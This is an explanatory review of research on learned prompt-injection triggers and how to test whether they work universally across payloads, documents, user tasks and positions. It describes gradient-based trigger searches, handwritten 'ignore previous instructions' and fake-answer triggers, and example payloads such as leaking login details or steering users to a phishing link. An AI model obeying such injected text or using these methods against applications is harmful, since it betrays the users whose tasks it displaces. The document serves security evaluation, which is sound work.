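# How universal are learned prompt injection triggers? Testing them on unseen instructions, documents and positions

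## What is a learned trigger, and what does it mean to call it universal?

Prompt injection is an attack on applications built around a large language model (LLM). The attacker places text in the model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which the attacker has no access to the conversation. The attacker instead plants the text in a web page, email or file, which the application later fetches on someone else's behalf.

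Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a recipe for lentil soup. In the middle of the recipe, the page's owner has added a request for a four-line poem about the sea. If the assistant replies with a poem, the injection has worked. The request for a summary is the *user task*, and the recipe is the *host document*. The request for the poem is the *payload*, the instruction that the attacker wants the model to carry out. The *insertion point* is the injection's position in the document or in the model's whole input. A bare request for a poem may well do nothing, since the model can take it for a stray sentence and leave it out of the summary. Attackers therefore add text around the payload, called the *trigger*, to make the model treat the payload as an instruction.

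Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, explain why prompt injection can work. The application joins its standing instructions, the user's request and the fetched document into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) for the model to process. Markers show where each part came from, but nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate, so the model has to infer from wording and context which sentences are instructions to follow and which are material to work on.

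Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, partly because the two use many of the same techniques. In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker and wants content that the developer trained the model to refuse. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the injected instruction can ask for something harmless in itself, such as a poem.

### Handwritten and learned triggers

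Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) introduced the split between payload and trigger in *Neural Exec*, and thought that researchers had neglected the trigger. Triggers at the time were handwritten. Most opened with blank lines or a row of separator characters, to suggest that the document had ended, and then told the model in plain language to disregard its task.

Handwritten triggers are easy to write, and anyone can read them and see what they are for. In *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that they depend on the writer's experience and lose much of their effect when the user's instruction or the data changes. This claim calls for some caution because the paper proposes a replacement. Handwritten triggers are also hard to adapt to a particular defence, so a defence that stops them may look stronger than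 it is. That problem exists whatever one thinks of the paper's own method.

A *learned trigger* is a string that an automated search has found, whether or not it reads as normal text. In *Neural Exec*, it consists of a prefix that goes before the payload and a suffix that goes after it. The attacker runs the search once and can then change the payload without changing either one. Hofer and colleagues use the same layout for their gradient-based attack. Such a search usually produces a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and bits of code. But Hofer and colleagues also tested a search in which one LLM writes candidate injections, a second LLM scores the results, and the program develops the promising candidates further. This search produced injections in coherent, rather commanding English.

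Most of the gradient-based searches descend from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) devised for jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The program starts with an arbitrary string and a reply the attacker wants. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which token replacements would make that reply more likely. These estimates are rough because gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a larger change. The program therefore tests a selection of the promising replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats. To find a string that works on many inputs, it pools the estimates across a set of inputs and judges each replacement by its combined effect on them. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, so the search itself runs on open-weight models.

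Zou and colleagues also called their strings universal, meaning that one suffix, added to any forbidden request, would get the model to comply. In that setting the model is supposed to answer the request, so the suffix does not have to displace another task. An injection must displace the user's task, which the attacker usually does not know. Liu and colleagues point out that a jailbreaker knows the context of the attack, while someone who plants text in a document does not know what users will ask about it or what else will be in the model's input. A trigger that works only with one question about one document is of little use to such an attacker, so some degree of universality is close to a practical requirement for injections.

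### The definition

Pasquini and colleagues write the requirement as follows:

For all α in A and all Σ in K:  G(Σ(Υ(α))) ≡ G(α)

Here α is a payload and Υ is the trigger, so Υ(α) is the payload with the trigger around it. Σ is the application's prompt, which contains the user task and a slot for outside text. G gives the model's output for the input in brackets. A is the set of all possible payloads, and K is the set of all possible prompts. The formula means that for every payload and every prompt, the model's output on the injected prompt is equivalent to its output on the payload alone. In the soup example, the assistant that has read the recipe page should respond as if someone had asked for a poem about the sea in an empty chat.

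The sign ≡ stands for something looser than equality. The model could write a thousand different poems about the sea, and any of them would satisfy the attacker, so Pasquini and colleagues count two outputs as equivalent if both fulfil the attacker's aim. This is sensible, but it brings a judgement into the definition, and somebody or something has to make that judgement in every trial. (In *Neural Exec* another call to an LLM does it.)

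The equation holds only if the model drops the original task, so a reply that contains both the summary and the poem does not satisfy it. Yet Pasquini and colleagues count such replies as successes, reporting them as "partial" executions alongside the "perfect" ones. Their headline success rate can therefore exceed the share of trials that meet their own definition. The equation also compares the model's reply under injection with its reply when it receives the payload openly. If the model would refuse the payload in an empty chat, then, read literally, the equation is satisfied by a refusal under injection. Universality in this sense is about getting the model to treat text as an instruction, so a fully universal trigger could still fail as a jailbreak.

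The equation as it stands makes no mention of the host document. Pasquini and colleagues add it because of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common design in which the application cuts documents into chunks and passes only the most relevant chunks to the model. An injection standing by itself is unlikely to be relevant to anything. The attacker does better to bury it in text that suits the expected query, and then the trigger has to keep working inside that text. The extended definition reads:

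For all α in A, all Σ in K and all g in V\*:  G(Σ(g ← Υ(α))) ≡ G(α)

The new letter g stands for the host document, which *Neural Exec* calls the "guide-text", and the arrow means that the attacker inserts the injection into it without a line break. V\* is the set of every string that the model's vocabulary can form, so the claim covers recipes, legal contracts, computer code and even pages of random characters.

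The definition has no separate symbol for the insertion point, which is implicit in the arrow. But Pasquini and colleagues write that the trigger should work however it is combined with the host document, and they placed injections at random positions during the search. Read generously, the definition therefore covers four things: the payload, the user task, the host document and the insertion point. A trigger that works across one of these can still fail across another.

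### From "for every" to "on average"

The definition covers every string, so no number of successful tests can prove that a trigger meets it, though a single failure shows that it doesn't. Even the finite sets used in place of every string are too large to test in full. For their search, Pasquini and colleagues assembled prompts from interchangeable parts, which gave about a million combinations, and drew payloads from a collection of roughly 50,000 instructions. Pairing every prompt with every payload gives up to 50 billion cases, even before host documents are varied.

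Researchers replace "for every" with an average over a sample, both when they search for a trigger and when they test it. The search program looks for the trigger that makes the wanted outputs most probable on average over sampled payloads, prompts and host documents. The researchers then run the finished trigger on a test sample and report the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the injection achieved the attacker's aim. In *Neural Exec*, the test sample was 100 prompts and payloads that were not used in the search.

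Papers have to report a success rate because they can't test every case, but this changes what "universal" means. Taken literally, a trigger that works 90 per cent of the time is not universal, since one trial in ten is a counterexample. No attack paper uses the word so strictly. In practice, a "universal" trigger is a single string with a high average success rate over some range of conditions, so the strength of the claim depends on that range. A high average over encyclopaedia articles is weak evidence that the trigger works in source code. An average also doesn't show where the failures are. Ten failures in a hundred might be scattered at random, or they might be every payload that asked for a translation. Even 100 successes in 100 random trials are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent.

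### Two kinds of string under one name

The word "universal" is older than prompt injection, and its history explains part of the present confusion. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas et al., 2023) traces the idea to computer vision, where researchers had found single perturbations that misled an image classifier on many images. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng et al., 2019) applied the idea to text. It defined a universal adversarial trigger as an "input-agnostic" sequence of tokens that makes a model give a particular prediction when added to any input from a dataset.

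Wallace and colleagues had already used much of the later method. They searched for triggers that minimised the average loss over a dataset, then measured them on a different set of examples. Adding one word cut a model's accuracy from 89.94 per cent to 0.55 per cent on examples where it had to recognise that one sentence follows from another. But they tested only small classifiers and question-answering models, plus GPT-2, an early text generator, and the triggers carried no instruction for a model to follow. They chose the target prediction in advance, and only the input varied. With GPT-2, they aimed for outputs with similar content rather than one exact output, because they reasoned that a strong language model would continue whatever the user wrote.

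Later work on instruction-following models did target exact outputs. Liu and colleagues describe a "static" objective, in which the attacker wants the same reply whatever the user's instruction or the data. They optimise one string towards that reply over several instructions and pieces of data, and they call the result universal. Such a *fixed-output string* closely resembles the 2019 triggers. It has no payload that could be swapped, so an attacker who wants a different reply has to run a new search.

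Unlike a fixed-output string, a trigger in the *Neural Exec* sense carries an exchangeable payload. Tests of a fixed-output string can show whether it still produces the same reply in new surroundings, but even success in ten thousand documents would reveal nothing about new payloads. Tests of a payload-carrying trigger can also show whether the model will carry out an instruction that was not used in the search for the trigger. In *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, Liang, Li and Yu (2024) aim for the more ambitious goal of a trigger that works for any target output in any context.

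Later papers still use "universal" in different ways. *SEAL* (2026), a paper on attacks against LLM agents (models that act through software tools), uses it for a trigger merged from several others that were each fitted to a single context. Hofer and colleagues call an attack "task-universal" when the attacker does not know which task the user will set, though their gradient search also varies the attacker's goal. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, use "universal adversarial trigger" for a string in a web page that makes a browsing agent perform one action chosen beforehand, such as clicking a certain link.

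| Work | What the attacker holds fixed | What "universal" ranges over |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | The string and the target prediction | Inputs from a dataset |
| Zou and colleagues | The suffix | Requests in a jailbreak |
| Pasquini and colleagues | The trigger | Payloads, prompts and host documents |
| Liu and colleagues, static objective | The string and the target reply | User instructions and data |
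| Hofer and colleagues, gradient search | The prefix and suffix | User tasks, contexts and attacker goals |
| Johnson and colleagues | The string and the kind of action | User instructions on one website, or a group of websites |

The last row covers two experiments by Johnson and colleagues, who call the strings from both universal. Both used an agent running Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In the first, they optimised a string for a single website over 25 user instructions and tried it on a test set of 200. They did this for five websites, and the lowest success rate was 83 per cent. In the second, they kept the instruction fixed and varied the website, looking for one string that would make the agent give away login details. That string obtained both username and password on seven of the eight login pages used in the search, and on three of eleven new ones. The gap between the experiments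 has more than one possible cause, because eleven pages is a small sample and leaking two credentials is a harder target than a click.

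## What does a sound test of universality look like?

Calling a trigger universal extends a success rate from the trials that were run to a much larger set that mostly were not. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the success rate as a statistical estimate, which researchers calculate from a sample to learn the chance of success in a wider population. The paper is about jailbreaking, where the population consists of forbidden requests. For prompt injection, the population is all the conditions that "universal" is meant to cover.

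Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish the success researchers want to detect from the verdicts of the person or program scoring the trials. The two can differ, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the difference.

### How new are the held-out conditions?

A held-out condition is a payload, document, task or position that was not used in the search, though it may closely resemble those that were.

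The weakest held-out test uses new cases drawn from the same pool as the training cases. Pasquini and colleagues tested their triggers this way on 100 cases, and set aside another 100 for deciding when to stop the search. Using two separate sets is good practice, because if researchers use the test score to decide when to stop, or to choose which of ten triggers to publish, the test set becomes part of the search.

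But these test cases were only partly new. Prompts about a single piece of prose used one of seven user tasks, such as summarising or translating into French, so a test prompt could count as unseen while combining a familiar task with a different paragraph. Pasquini and colleagues also removed any payload that a model could answer in fewer than 150 characters, because they expected such payloads to give the search little useful feedback. The test payloads came from the same filtered pool, so the test did not measure whether the triggers fail on payloads with short answers. Success on new draws from the pool shows that a trigger has not merely adapted to its training cases, and we can expect similar success on further draws.

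A stronger test uses a new pool of the same kind. A trigger optimised on one collection of instructions could be tested on instructions that other people wrote for another purpose, and one optimised on encyclopaedia paragraphs could be tested on newspaper paragraphs. The trigger then cannot rely on quirks of the first collection, such as a common opening verb or a filter on length. If it still succeeds, we can reasonably expect it to work on ordinary instructions or prose, at least where these resemble the two pools.

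The most demanding test tries the trigger in a new domain, for example on source code after it was optimised on prose. Hofer and colleagues ran a test of this kind with *AgentDojo*, a test environment in which agents use simulated tools such as email and calendars. It has four suites of tasks: office work, banking, travel and team chat. They optimised their universal attacks on tasks from three suites and kept the travel suite for testing. Success in a new domain suggests that the trigger exploits something the domains have in common. However, travel is only one new domain, so twenty travel tasks can show fairly well how a trigger performs there but provide much less evidence about medical records or spreadsheets.

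A trigger may fail in a new domain because it depends on features of its training domains, or because the new domain is hard for any injection. Hofer and colleagues found that payloads with no trigger succeeded about a quarter of the time in the chat suite and almost never in the travel suite. A trigger could therefore do worse in the travel suite than in the chat suite without having overfitted.

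### Varying one condition, then several

Suppose a trigger succeeds in 95 per cent of trials under training conditions, but in only 60 per cent when the payload, document, user task and insertion point are all new. The drop alone doesn't show which changes caused it. To find out, the researcher can return to the training conditions and replace one component at a time. If the rate stays near 95 per cent with new payloads, tasks or insertion points but falls to 62 per cent with new documents, the documents account for most of the loss.

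Tests of this kind can still miss failures that need two changes at once. For example, a trigger might work when the payload asks for code and the document is an essay, and also when the payload asks for a poem and the document is a computer program. It may still fail when the payload asks for code inside a program, because the model mistakes the request for a programmer's comment. Each of the four components can be seen or unseen, so a thorough test would sample from all 16 combinations.

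The usual way to catch such failures is a crossed design, which tests every payload with every user task. *AgentDojo* (2024) does this within each environment by pairing user tasks with injection tasks (its name for the attacker's goals). Hofer and colleagues selected five user tasks and four injection tasks from each of its four suites, which gave 80 pairs. They optimised their universal attacks on 18 pairs, made from three user tasks and two injection tasks in each of three suites. They could then report success separately for pairs with both, one or neither of the tasks seen during optimisation, and for the held-out suite.

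This design is better than a single split between training and test, though some of its groups are small. If all the training tasks also appear in the evaluation, as the category "both seen" implies, then only 12 of the 80 pairs combine an unseen user task with an unseen injection task from a familiar suite. Those 12 pairs come from six user tasks and six injection tasks. The travel suite changes the user tasks, attacker goals, tools and data together, so the design can show a loss there but not which change caused it.

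### What an average can hide

In the invented results below, a researcher has drawn 400 payloads at random from a collection of instructions and sorted them by type afterwards.

| Type of payload | Trials | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | 160 | 157 | 98% |
| Make a list | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| Write a poem or story | 60 | 58 | 97% |
| Write code | 48 | 46 | 96% |
| Translate a passage | 32 | 1 | 3% |
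| All payloads | 400 | 360 | 90% |

The trigger almost always works on four types of payload but almost never on the fifth, translations. Its overall success rate is still 90 per cent because the collection happened to contain few translations. If each type counted equally, the average would be 78 per cent. A paper could fairly report only the 90 per cent, but most readers would then assume that the trigger fails now and then on all types of payload.

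The same thing happens with real data. For their fixed replies, Liu and colleagues reported average success of 81 per cent over seven user tasks, but only 36 per cent on summarisation. Readers can see the weak result because the paper includes every cell of the table.

The relevant success rate also depends on the reader. An attacker usually has a particular payload in mind and needs the rate for that type. The average would suit an attacker who picks payloads at random, which seems unlikely. Someone defending an application should worry most about the cells with the highest rates. The lowest cell matters most for the claim of universality, since a trigger that works "for every payload" must also work for translations.

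However, the result in the lowest cell can be misleading, because success rates in small cells vary a lot by chance. If a trigger has a true success rate of 90 per cent everywhere, and 200 trials are divided into 20 cells of ten, there is about a 77 per cent chance that at least one cell will show seven or fewer successes. A researcher who finds a weak cell should therefore run new trials in that cell before reporting a weakness.

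### The generalisation gap

The *generalisation gap* is the success rate on training conditions minus the success rate on held-out conditions. If a trigger succeeds in 96 per cent of trials on the cases used in the search and 91 per cent on new ones, the gap is five percentage points. A paper can report separate gaps for new payloads, new documents and so on, and the gap may be larger when all of these change together.

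Calculating the gap requires the success rate on the training cases under the same scoring rule, but Pasquini and colleagues give success rates only for the test set. Those rates are enough to judge how useful the triggers would be on similar cases, which was the researchers' main interest, but they don't show how much less often the triggers succeeded outside the training set.

A trigger can have a small gap between its training and held-out success rates and still be poor. One that works 10 per cent of the time on both sets has no gap but is nearly useless. A large gap may mean that the search overfitted, or that the held-out cases are harder. An easy way to check is to test handwritten triggers on both sets, because nobody optimised them on the training cases. If their success also drops by 20 points, then a 20-point drop for the learned trigger probably reflects harder cases rather than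 overfitting.

### How much can 100 trials show?

Suppose that a trigger succeeds in 91 of 100 held-out trials. The true rate in the population could be somewhat higher or lower, and a confidence interval gives the range that fits the data reasonably well. For proportions, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95 per cent level. With p = 0.91 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 84 to 95 per cent. With n = 400 and the same rate, it narrows to about 88 to 93 per cent. The Wilson formula is more reliable for rates near 0 or 100 per cent than the simpler "plus or minus" formula in many textbooks, which gives a margin of error of zero after 100 successes in 100 trials.

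The gap between training and held-out success rates is more uncertain than either rate alone because both rates have sampling error. If the trigger succeeded in 96 of 100 training trials and 91 of 100 held-out trials, the 95 per cent interval for the gap would run from about −2 to 13 points. Those results would be consistent with a trigger that works equally well on new cases or one whose success rate drops by about 13 points.

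These calculations assume that the trials are independent, and in injection tests they often aren't. Suppose that the 100 trials consist of ten payloads, each tried in ten documents. If the model tends to obey or ignore a payload regardless of the document, the second trial with that payload mostly repeats the first. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

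In this formula, m is the number of trials per payload, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of trials that share a payload. If ρ is 0, all 100 trials count as independent. If ρ is 1, every trial of a given payload has the same outcome, so the researcher has in effect run only ten trials. With ρ at 0.5, the effective number is about 18, and the interval around 91 per cent widens to roughly 70 to 98. If a researcher can run only 100 trials, testing 100 payloads in 100 documents usually reveals more about the population than testing ten payloads ten times each.

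A thousand trials with one trigger can measure that trigger very precisely, but they provide only one observation of the method that produced it. Hofer and colleagues ran each search with four random seeds, which captures variation between searches, and tested each resulting injection six times, which captures randomness in the agent. For a universal attack tested on all 80 pairs, this comes to 1,920 trials but only four independent triggers.

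Papers also combine attempts in different ways. Hofer and colleagues report the ordinary success rate alongside the share of cases in which at least one of four attempts succeeded. The two rates can differ widely. If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, at least one of four will succeed 76 per cent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing one kind of rate with the other to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The term "top-1" can also mislead, because Chouldechova and colleagues use it for the best response chosen from several, while Pasquini and colleagues use it for a single response in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

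### Three ways to score a trial

A test needs a scoring rule, and the choice of rule affects both the result and the range of payloads the test can include.

Pasquini and colleagues used an LLM as judge. It received the payload and the target model's output, and answered yes, no or partly to whether the model had executed the payload. In one "partly" case, the user had asked for documentation of some code and the payload asked for famous paintings. The model described the paintings and then documented the code. An LLM judge can assess open-ended payloads, whose acceptable answers can't all be listed in advance, and it allows a test with hundreds of different instructions.

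The weak point is the judge's accuracy. The judge, Mixtral-8x7B, was also one of the four target models, so in part of the experiment it assessed its own output. If Mixtral misreads a payload while answering it, it could misread it the same way while scoring. Pasquini and colleagues checked the judging prompt by hand on 20 pairs of prompts and payloads. Even if the judge had been right on all 20, its error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. They also used those pairs while developing the judging prompt, so the pairs were not held out.

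An LLM judge validated on one kind of output may do badly on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of jailbreaking, compared four LLM judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to harmful requests and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. They did poorly because changes of attack, model and subject could alter the replies in ways that their original validation had not covered. This result may overstate the problem for injections, since deciding whether a reply contains a list of paintings is easier than deciding whether it is harmful. The study also labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The warning still applies to injections, though, because injected models produce plenty of odd, half-finished text.

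*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "successes" that humans confirm. With a reported rate of 90 per cent and a precision of 80 per cent, the corrected rate is 72 per cent. This removes false successes, but a fuller correction would also add the share of trials that the judge wrongly marked as failures. Researchers can estimate both the precision and this share by labelling a random sample of the judge's verdicts by hand, as long as the sample comes from the same models and attacks as the test.

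Matching text is simpler. For fixed replies, Liu and colleagues counted a success only if the response exactly matched the wanted phrase. When the attacker wanted to add certain content to an otherwise relevant answer, they searched for a keyword, such as a web address. GPT-4 then checked whether the responses containing the keyword also addressed the user's request. Text matching takes little compute, and anyone can reproduce it. But a keyword search alone counts a reply as a success even if it warns the user not to visit the address, and an exact match rejects a reply that adds one polite sentence. Researchers must also know the wanted words in advance, so the method suits fixed replies but rules out most payloads that ask for a poem or a summary.

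*AgentDojo* checks the final state of the simulated environment instead of judging the agent's text. If the attacker wanted an email sent, a program checks whether the email exists and has the right content. Talking about sending it doesn't count. This method comes closest to measuring the damage, but it works only for payloads that leave a trace in the environment, and somebody has to write a correct check for each one. It also mixes obedience with competence, because the injection counts as a failure if the agent abandons the user's task but then bungles the attacker's request. A weak model can therefore look secure.

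In the following invented case, the user asks for a summary of a soup recipe, and the payload is an instruction for the agent to email "lunch at noon" to Ana. The keyword is "lunch at noon", and the judge is given only the written reply.

| What the agent does | Keyword | LLM judge | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to email "lunch at noon" to Ana, but never does | Success | Probably success | Failure |
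| Sends the email and replies with only the recipe summary | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Warns the user of a hidden request to email "lunch at noon" | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Emails "lunch at noon" to the wrong person and reports it done | Success | Probably success | Failure |

Hofer and colleagues could measure such disagreement because they used an LLM judge to guide one of their searches and state checks for the final results. On attacks against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the judge labelled every real success correctly, but only 52.3 per cent of the attacks it labelled successful were real successes. Its overall accuracy was 53.1 per cent, and these figures imply that it labelled about 98 per cent of cases successful. The judge received only the agent's first response, though, and its instructions were to give high marks for intent and partial progress. That may be sensible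 for guiding a search, but it would be a poor way to produce a published success rate.

The same judge classified 85.9 per cent of attacks on GPT-5 correctly, but its precision was only 29.4 per cent. Its accuracy was high because most of the attacks failed and it labelled most of those failures correctly. A single accuracy figure can therefore hide the false positives that inflate a success rate.

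### What should the trigger be compared with?

Any test first needs to compare the trigger's success rate with that of the bare payload, in the same documents, at the same positions and with the same user tasks. If the payload succeeds 91 per cent of the time with the trigger and 80 per cent without it, the trigger adds only 11 percentage points. Hofer and colleagues included this baseline and also tested the payload surrounded by as many random tokens as the optimised trigger contained. This second comparison helps to separate the effect of the particular string from that of putting any strange text in a document.

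Researchers should also give the model the payload openly, as the user's own request. The definition of a universal trigger compares the injected response with the response to this request, so it is odd to leave this baseline out. The baseline also sets a practical ceiling. If the model can complete only 70 per cent of the payloads when a user asks for them, a trigger that achieves 63 per cent has done well. According to Hofer and colleagues, *AgentDojo* tests the injection tasks on their own as user tasks. It can also run its ordinary user tasks without an attack, which shows what the agent can do normally.

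Without this ceiling, a score of zero is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues report 0.00 for every handwritten or bare injection they tried on Llama-2-7b-chat, across all seven tasks and three kinds of goal. Many of the goals were plainly malicious, and the model's developer had trained it to refuse such requests. The injections may never have displaced the user's task, or the model might have refused the same requests from the user. Making each request directly as the user would have helped distinguish these explanations.

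A learned trigger takes hours of computing to produce, so a test should check whether it works better than handwritten ones. Pasquini and colleagues collected 12 handwritten triggers from earlier papers and blog posts, and sensibly compared their own triggers with the best of the 12 as well as the average. The comparison still slightly favored the learned triggers, because the search had adapted each one to its target model and to the kind of prompts in the test, while the handwritten triggers were used unchanged. A stricter comparison would let a person spend a few hours revising the handwritten triggers on the training cases before the test.

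The last comparison is between runs of the same search with different random seeds, with results reported for every run and not just the best one. Pasquini and colleagues show two triggers that differ only in the seed. They share about 5 per cent of their tokens and have the same average score. This is mildly reassuring about the method, but the triggers could still fail on different payloads. One might fail on translations and the other on code, so an attacker with both could succeed on either payload even though neither trigger is universal. Only results broken down by payload type for each seed would show whether this happens.

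## Does a trigger work with instructions it was not trained on?

A learned trigger is worth searching for mainly because the attacker can reuse it with other payloads. Pasquini and colleagues first tested this in *Neural Exec* (2024), where they found triggers using one set of instructions and tried them on another. The triggers succeeded in 91 per cent of trials on average, but the new instructions came from the same collection as the old ones. Later studies used quite different payloads, and their results vary much more.

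### The Neural Exec experiment

Earlier studies of prompt injection used two to five payloads, which the researchers chose by hand. Pasquini and colleagues instead took theirs from the large set of instructions used to train Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, leaving out those with short answers. The remaining instructions include requests for five famous paintings, a list of reasons people overeat, and a function that converts Roman numerals to integers.

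The prompts came in four formats. In the first, the model receives a passage of prose and a request to summarise it, translate it or do something similar. In the second, it receives a piece of code and a request for documentation or an optimised version. In the third, it receives several texts to compare or merge. The fourth imitates a RAG application, with a question and several extracts that may contain the answer. The prose came from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about short passages, and the code came from the Code Alpaca collection. When a prompt needed several texts, a language model wrote the others by paraphrasing the same passage. The system prompt (an application's standing instructions) also varied. In one prompt, the user asks for a summary of a passage about the politician Edmund Burke, and the request for reasons why people overeat is in the middle of that passage.

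In each round, the search program drew a new batch of prompts and payloads. It ran until the average loss on 100 cases set aside for this check stopped falling, usually after 150 to 250 rounds. The loss measures how improbable the wanted replies are.

Pasquini and colleagues ran a separate search for each of four open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, OpenChat3.5 and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. Each search started from random tokens and produced a 15-token prefix and a 5-token suffix. They then tried each trigger on the 100 held-out cases and used an LLM to judge the outcomes. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are evidence about the method but little evidence of how current assistants would respond.

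The average success rate across the four models was 91 per cent, and the paper reports about 95 per cent for Llama-3. The learned triggers succeeded at least twice as often as the best of the 12 handwritten ones, even though only the handwritten triggers kept line breaks, which help separate a payload from the text before it.

Pasquini and colleagues report the largest relative gain on OpenChat3.5, an increase of 500 per cent over the best handwritten trigger. Taken literally, this means six times the success rate, but they may mean five times, since they seem to describe a doubling elsewhere as an improvement of 200 per cent. Either way, the best handwritten trigger can't have succeeded in more than a fifth of its trials. The ratio is so large mainly because the handwritten triggers did badly on OpenChat3.5, so it doesn't show that this model was the easiest target for a learned trigger.

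All these rates include partial executions. A bar chart in the paper shows the partial and perfect shares for each model, but the text discusses only the combined rate.

### How far the result reaches

Without a success rate for the training cases, readers can't calculate the exact generalisation gap. But training success can't exceed 100 per cent, so the average gap is at most nine points, give or take sampling error. This is a good result, though perhaps not a surprising one. Twenty tokens leave little room to memorise thousands of instructions, and constantly changing batches make the search unlikely to favour any particular instruction. A trigger could score well in the search only if it worked on most instructions of the kind in the collection.

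The test can't show much about instructions of other kinds. A payload counted as new if it was absent from the training set, so a request for five famous painters would have counted as new even if the search had used the one for five famous paintings. The paper mentions no check for near-duplicates.

A hundred payloads are also too few to show much about rare kinds of instruction. If 2 per cent of the collection were translation requests, about 13 per cent of test sets this size would contain none. Even if a test set did include them, readers couldn't see a weakness on them, because Pasquini and colleagues don't break their results down by type of payload.

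The payload, user task, document and insertion point also changed together from trial to trial, so the results can't show which of them caused a failure. This is less of a problem because the overall rate was high, so all the changes together could have lowered it by at most nine points on average. But that nine-point limit applies only to payloads, tasks and documents like those in the training pools.

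The definition of a universal trigger also leaves out instructions that only make sense in context. It compares the output with the model's answer to the bare payload, which the search also used as its target. This works for a request for five famous paintings, but not for "double every amount in the summary", because a model that receives only this sentence has no summary to change. An attacker who wants to falsify a financial report would need an instruction that depends on context, and success with self-contained requests is at best indirect evidence that a trigger would work with one.

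The paper does show individual attacks with payloads closer to what an attacker might want, such as persuading the user to log in to a bank through the attacker's link. It also describes a harmless live demonstration on HuggingChat, a public chat service, where the payload was an instruction to convince the user that Pasquini did not exist and to look for Spiderman instead. These examples show that such payloads can work, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

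### A payload with a one-word answer

The short-answer instructions that Pasquini and colleagues discarded have some practical relevance, because an attacker may well want a short output, such as a link or a single word. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) tried one such payload in *SecAlign*, where they tested a defence against prompt injection. Their attacks included Neural Exec triggers, and they also attacked the undefended models for comparison. The payload was an instruction to print exactly "Hacked!". They placed it at the end of each of 208 texts and counted a success only if the reply began with that word.

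The Neural Exec attack combined the learned prefix and suffix with a handwritten sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Another attack used that kind of sentence without the learned trigger. A third, also handwritten, gave a fake answer to the user's task, so that the task appeared finished, and then presented the payload as the next task. The table gives the success rates on undefended models. Chen and colleagues themselves had trained the last three models in the table to follow instructions.

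| Model | "Ignore" sentence | "Ignore" sentence with learned trigger | Fake answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 24% | 63% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18% | 20% | 59% |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 34% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 32% | 89% |
| Llama-7B | 10% | 2% | 45% |

The first two columns can be compared fairly directly because they use the same payload, texts, position and scoring rule. The learned trigger added 39 points on Llama3-8B-Instruct and two on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the latter well within sampling error. On Llama-7B, it made the attack less successful. The fake answer did better than the learned trigger on four of the five models. However, Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the user's task and can write an answer to fit it, whereas a universal trigger is supposed to work without that knowledge.

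The payload may well be responsible for part of the drop from the 95 per cent that Pasquini and colleagues give for Llama-3 to the 63 per cent here, but we can't tell how much from these numbers because the tests also differed in other ways. The scoring rule probably explains some of the drop. A model that first summarised the text and then printed "Hacked!" would count as a failure in this test but as a partial success in the earlier one. The extra "ignore" sentence could have helped or hindered the trigger. The choice of texts and position should have raised the success rate, since short texts and an injection at the end both favour the attacker, according to Chen and colleagues.

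Chen and colleagues also isolated the effect of the payload, but only with handwritten triggers. They kept the same texts and changed what the model had to print. With the fake answer, success on an undefended model was 45 per cent for "Hacked", 35 per cent for "Hello World" and 88 per cent for "Serendipity". With the "ignore" sentence, the rates were 10, 3 and 28 per cent. Chen and colleagues note that success rose with the harmless word and fell with the two-word phrase.

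These payloads differ only in the words to print, yet one handwritten trigger was nearly twice as successful with "Serendipity" as with "Hacked". An average over a hundred mixed instructions could hide differences at least as large. Learned triggers may be more or less sensitive to the choice of word. Repeating the experiment with them would show which, and would not require a new search.

### Copying any text

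Many later tests of learned strings can't help with this question because they never change the payload. Pan, Liu and Xiao (2025), in *OET*, a toolkit for evaluating optimised injections, used documents from eight datasets, but their payload always asked the model to print "sql injection". In the experiments of Johnson and colleagues on web agents, the search looks for a string *t* that minimises

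−Σᵢ log p(y | aᵢ, t, bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the parts of the i-th prompt before and after the string, and y is the output the attacker wants. The prompt changes from case to case, but y has no index, so the string only ever has to produce one output. Liang and colleagues, in their work on "precise control", let the output vary as well. In simplified form, their search minimises

−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | aᵢ, t₁, yᵢ, t₂, bᵢ)

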